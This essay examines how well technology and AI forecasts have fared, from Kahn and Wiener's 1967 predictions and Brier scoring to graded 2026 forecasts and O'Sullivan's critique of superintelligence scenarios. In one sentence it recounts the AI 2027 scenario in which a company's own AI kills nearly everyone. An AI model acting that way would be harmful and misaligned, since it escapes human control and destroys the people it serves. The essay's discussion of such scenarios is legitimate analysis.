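In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, starts from what he expects to stay the same. He writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and "swim in lakes". He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant and whole classes of jobs to disappear. He argues that people will find new jobs because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. He points out that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. For 2035 he offers only guesses, such as solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next.

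People still play chess against one another, which supports his view of human nature, but there is also evidence against it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 458* (2026) that he confides in AI systems about his personal life, and that one persuaded him to go back to therapy.

Altman's method can mislead because people with the same wants may behave very differently once technology changes what they can have. People liked sugar and fat long before factories made them cheap, and obesity rose once they were. Abundance also can't satisfy everyone who wants more than other people have. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, everyone has enough, but Manhattan penthouses are harder to afford than ever.

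### The hundred innovations of 1967

The closest test of these methods is how well earlier forecasters did over several decades. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each one on a five-point scale:

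1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 per cent of the hundred forecasts were accurate, meaning that their average grade was 2 or lower. The best included cheap worldwide communication, satellite broadcasts to homes and the use of computers throughout business. The worst included human hibernation and digging mines with nuclear explosives.

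Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They may have meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance. But they described another 25 "less likely" innovations as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies chances of up to 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser infers that they must have given the innovations on the main list a higher chance than that. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

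The Brier score shows how much overconfidence costs. For each forecast, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave every innovation a 90 per cent chance, and was right about 45 per cent of them, would average

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

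Albright divided the innovations into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field, including health, materials, aerospace and biotechnology. If each computing forecast had been made with 90 per cent confidence, together they would have a Brier score of 0.17, much better than guessing. Kahn and Wiener had no trend to extend for hibernation, but Albright suggests that Moore's law may have made computing more predictable, since forecasters could extend it and ask what people would do with cheaper computers.

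Medicine is one of the fields where Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were poor. If that pattern still holds, forecasters should predict the number of AI systems doing research more accurately than what those systems will achieve in medicine. Amodei's medical forecasts may differ from Kahn and Wiener's, however, because he assumes that superhuman researchers will do the work and they did not.

### Why such records are hard to score

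Muehlhauser (2019) later looked for better evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives seven reasons why he found it difficult to learn much from any of the studies. One is that many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Another is that some forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them.

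Few forecasters said how confident they were, and few had much incentive to be accurate, since nobody planned to check. Most studies also lack a baseline, such as what ordinary educated people would have predicted at the time. Without one, a high score may only mean the questions were easy. Muehlhauser adds that the studies rarely show why one method did better than another, and that old forecasts may differ too much from the ones people need now.

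Some of his examples can be checked against what happened, and they were fairly accurate. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which was about 10 too high. Both quantities had been rising steadily for decades, as computing power had.

The measured accuracy of forecasts can depend as much on who judges them as on the forecasts themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil rated 86 per cent of his own predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. When Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate a similar set, they judged about 42 per cent true or weakly true.

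A 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues avoids several of these problems. They scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, so expertise can help with forecasts over decades, but only on some subjects.

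### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, attributed bad forecasts to two kinds of failure in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, a forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Shortly before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that practical flying machines were impossible. In a failure of imagination, the decisive facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster assumes there are none. In 1835 Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars are made of, but within a few decades astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into colours.

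Exploratory engineering helps against failures of nerve but not failures of imagination, since it uses only known physics. *Welcome to the Future* describes Clarke's lists of inventions that people had long expected and ones that surprised everyone, such as X-rays. The expected list includes submarines and telephones, but also teleportation and levitation, so the fact that people have long imagined a technology is poor evidence that it will arrive.

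Most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and readers who allowed six to 18 months for what the leaders expected in six would have done well.

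Even one-year forecasts are often wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Only 48 per cent were fully right, hardly better than Kahn and Wiener managed over 33 years. But the two sets of questions may not be equally hard, and without a baseline nobody can tell which forecasters were more skilful.

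### Forecasts that came due in 2026

Several forecasts about AI and science can be scored now:

| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025: systems that can "figure out novel insights" will likely arrive in 2026 | Claude supplied the decisive idea for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Right |
| Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | Public models proved famous theorems but fell short of a competent employee on open-ended research | Not met at the earliest date, still open |
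| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: by early 2026, AI makes the leading company's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster | Companies published different measures of their own progress | Nobody outside can score it |
| Clark, May 2026: by November, AI is "highly relevant" to advancing biology | Claude agents searched DNA databases for new enzyme systems and designed working proteins | Right, but loosely worded |

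Altman's forecast was correct on any reasonable reading, although he didn't define an insight and GPT-5 had already helped with open problems in mathematics. Amodei's is harder to score because he said "could" without giving a probability. If he meant a 20 per cent chance, a miss adds only 0.04 to his Brier score. He later made a forecast that can clearly fail. Kokotajlo and his co-authors quote him as saying that AI would match a country of geniuses "almost certainly no later than 2030".

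Clark also predicts that by April 2027 a team of people and an AI system will make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize, though the committee may take decades to award it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not fulfil the prediction, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

*AI 2027* leaves out the biggest scientific event of 2026, when AI proved famous theorems. Its chapters on that year cover faster AI research, spying and trouble for junior programmers, and a flood of new inventions comes only in 2028, after superintelligence. In reality, mathematics changed first, while AI systems still had poor judgement. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did foresee the poor judgement. They compared the AI of early 2026 to a "scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management, a description that fits Epoch AI's test results fairly well.

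Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their scenario, AI 2027. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. They had expected AI to score 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than they predicted. These grades do not cover the scenario's predictions for the years after superintelligence.

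When forecasters revise the date of superintelligence, their dates for the period after it change too. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after three months of new evidence, Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Who benefits from the scenarios

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, thinks such forecasts mainly serve the people who make them. His essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) calls them "politics masked as predictions". A company that says it is building the last invention people will need can attract enormous investment. If it also warns that the invention might kill everyone, it can present itself as the only responsible builder. He argues that governments meanwhile pay less attention to people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse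 workers under constant electronic surveillance.

O'Sullivan thinks the forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, because they draw money and researchers away from other kinds of AI. He notes that since the mid-twentieth century, people have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. In his view, that date is always close enough to justify spending now, while still delaying accountability.

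The criticism fits Altman, Amodei and Clark best, since all three help run companies that gain if investors believe them. But by Todd's scoring, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had less to gain. Todd's scoring covers only what AI can do over 18 months, and a leader who predicted that accurately could still be far too hopeful about who would benefit. O'Sullivan's point that the predicted date keeps receding is also weaker than when he made it, now that AI has settled problems that defeated mathematicians for more than a century.

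*AI 2027* fits his account less well. In the darker ending, the company's own AI kills nearly everyone, and the authors have since campaigned for regulation. The AI Futures Project's publications list includes proposals from August 2026 for pacing American AI development and Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. O'Sullivan could answer that warnings also make superintelligence seem inevitable. He has a point, because superintelligence arrives by 2028 in both endings, and people don't decide against building it in either.

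Clark replies to critics that societies have to "explore the future, or retreat from the present". He argues that people who refuse to think about more capable AI can only react when it arrives. MacAskill draws a similar lesson from the seminars he attended in 2012 and 2013 for Bostrom's book on superintelligence. He found them frustratingly speculative, but now thinks he was wrong because the work became enormously influential. Influence doesn't show that the ideas were right, and O'Sullivan objects to this influence. But some decisions need preparation, such as the rules on AI advice for governments.

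O'Sullivan wants people to keep thinking about the future. He proposes that citizens' assemblies get real authority over contentious uses of AI, that workers help decide how software manages them, and that the public own some computing power. Someone could write scenarios in which these institutions exist when superintelligence arrives, or in which they prevent anyone from building it. Such scenarios would also begin to fill the gap that MacAskill complains about.
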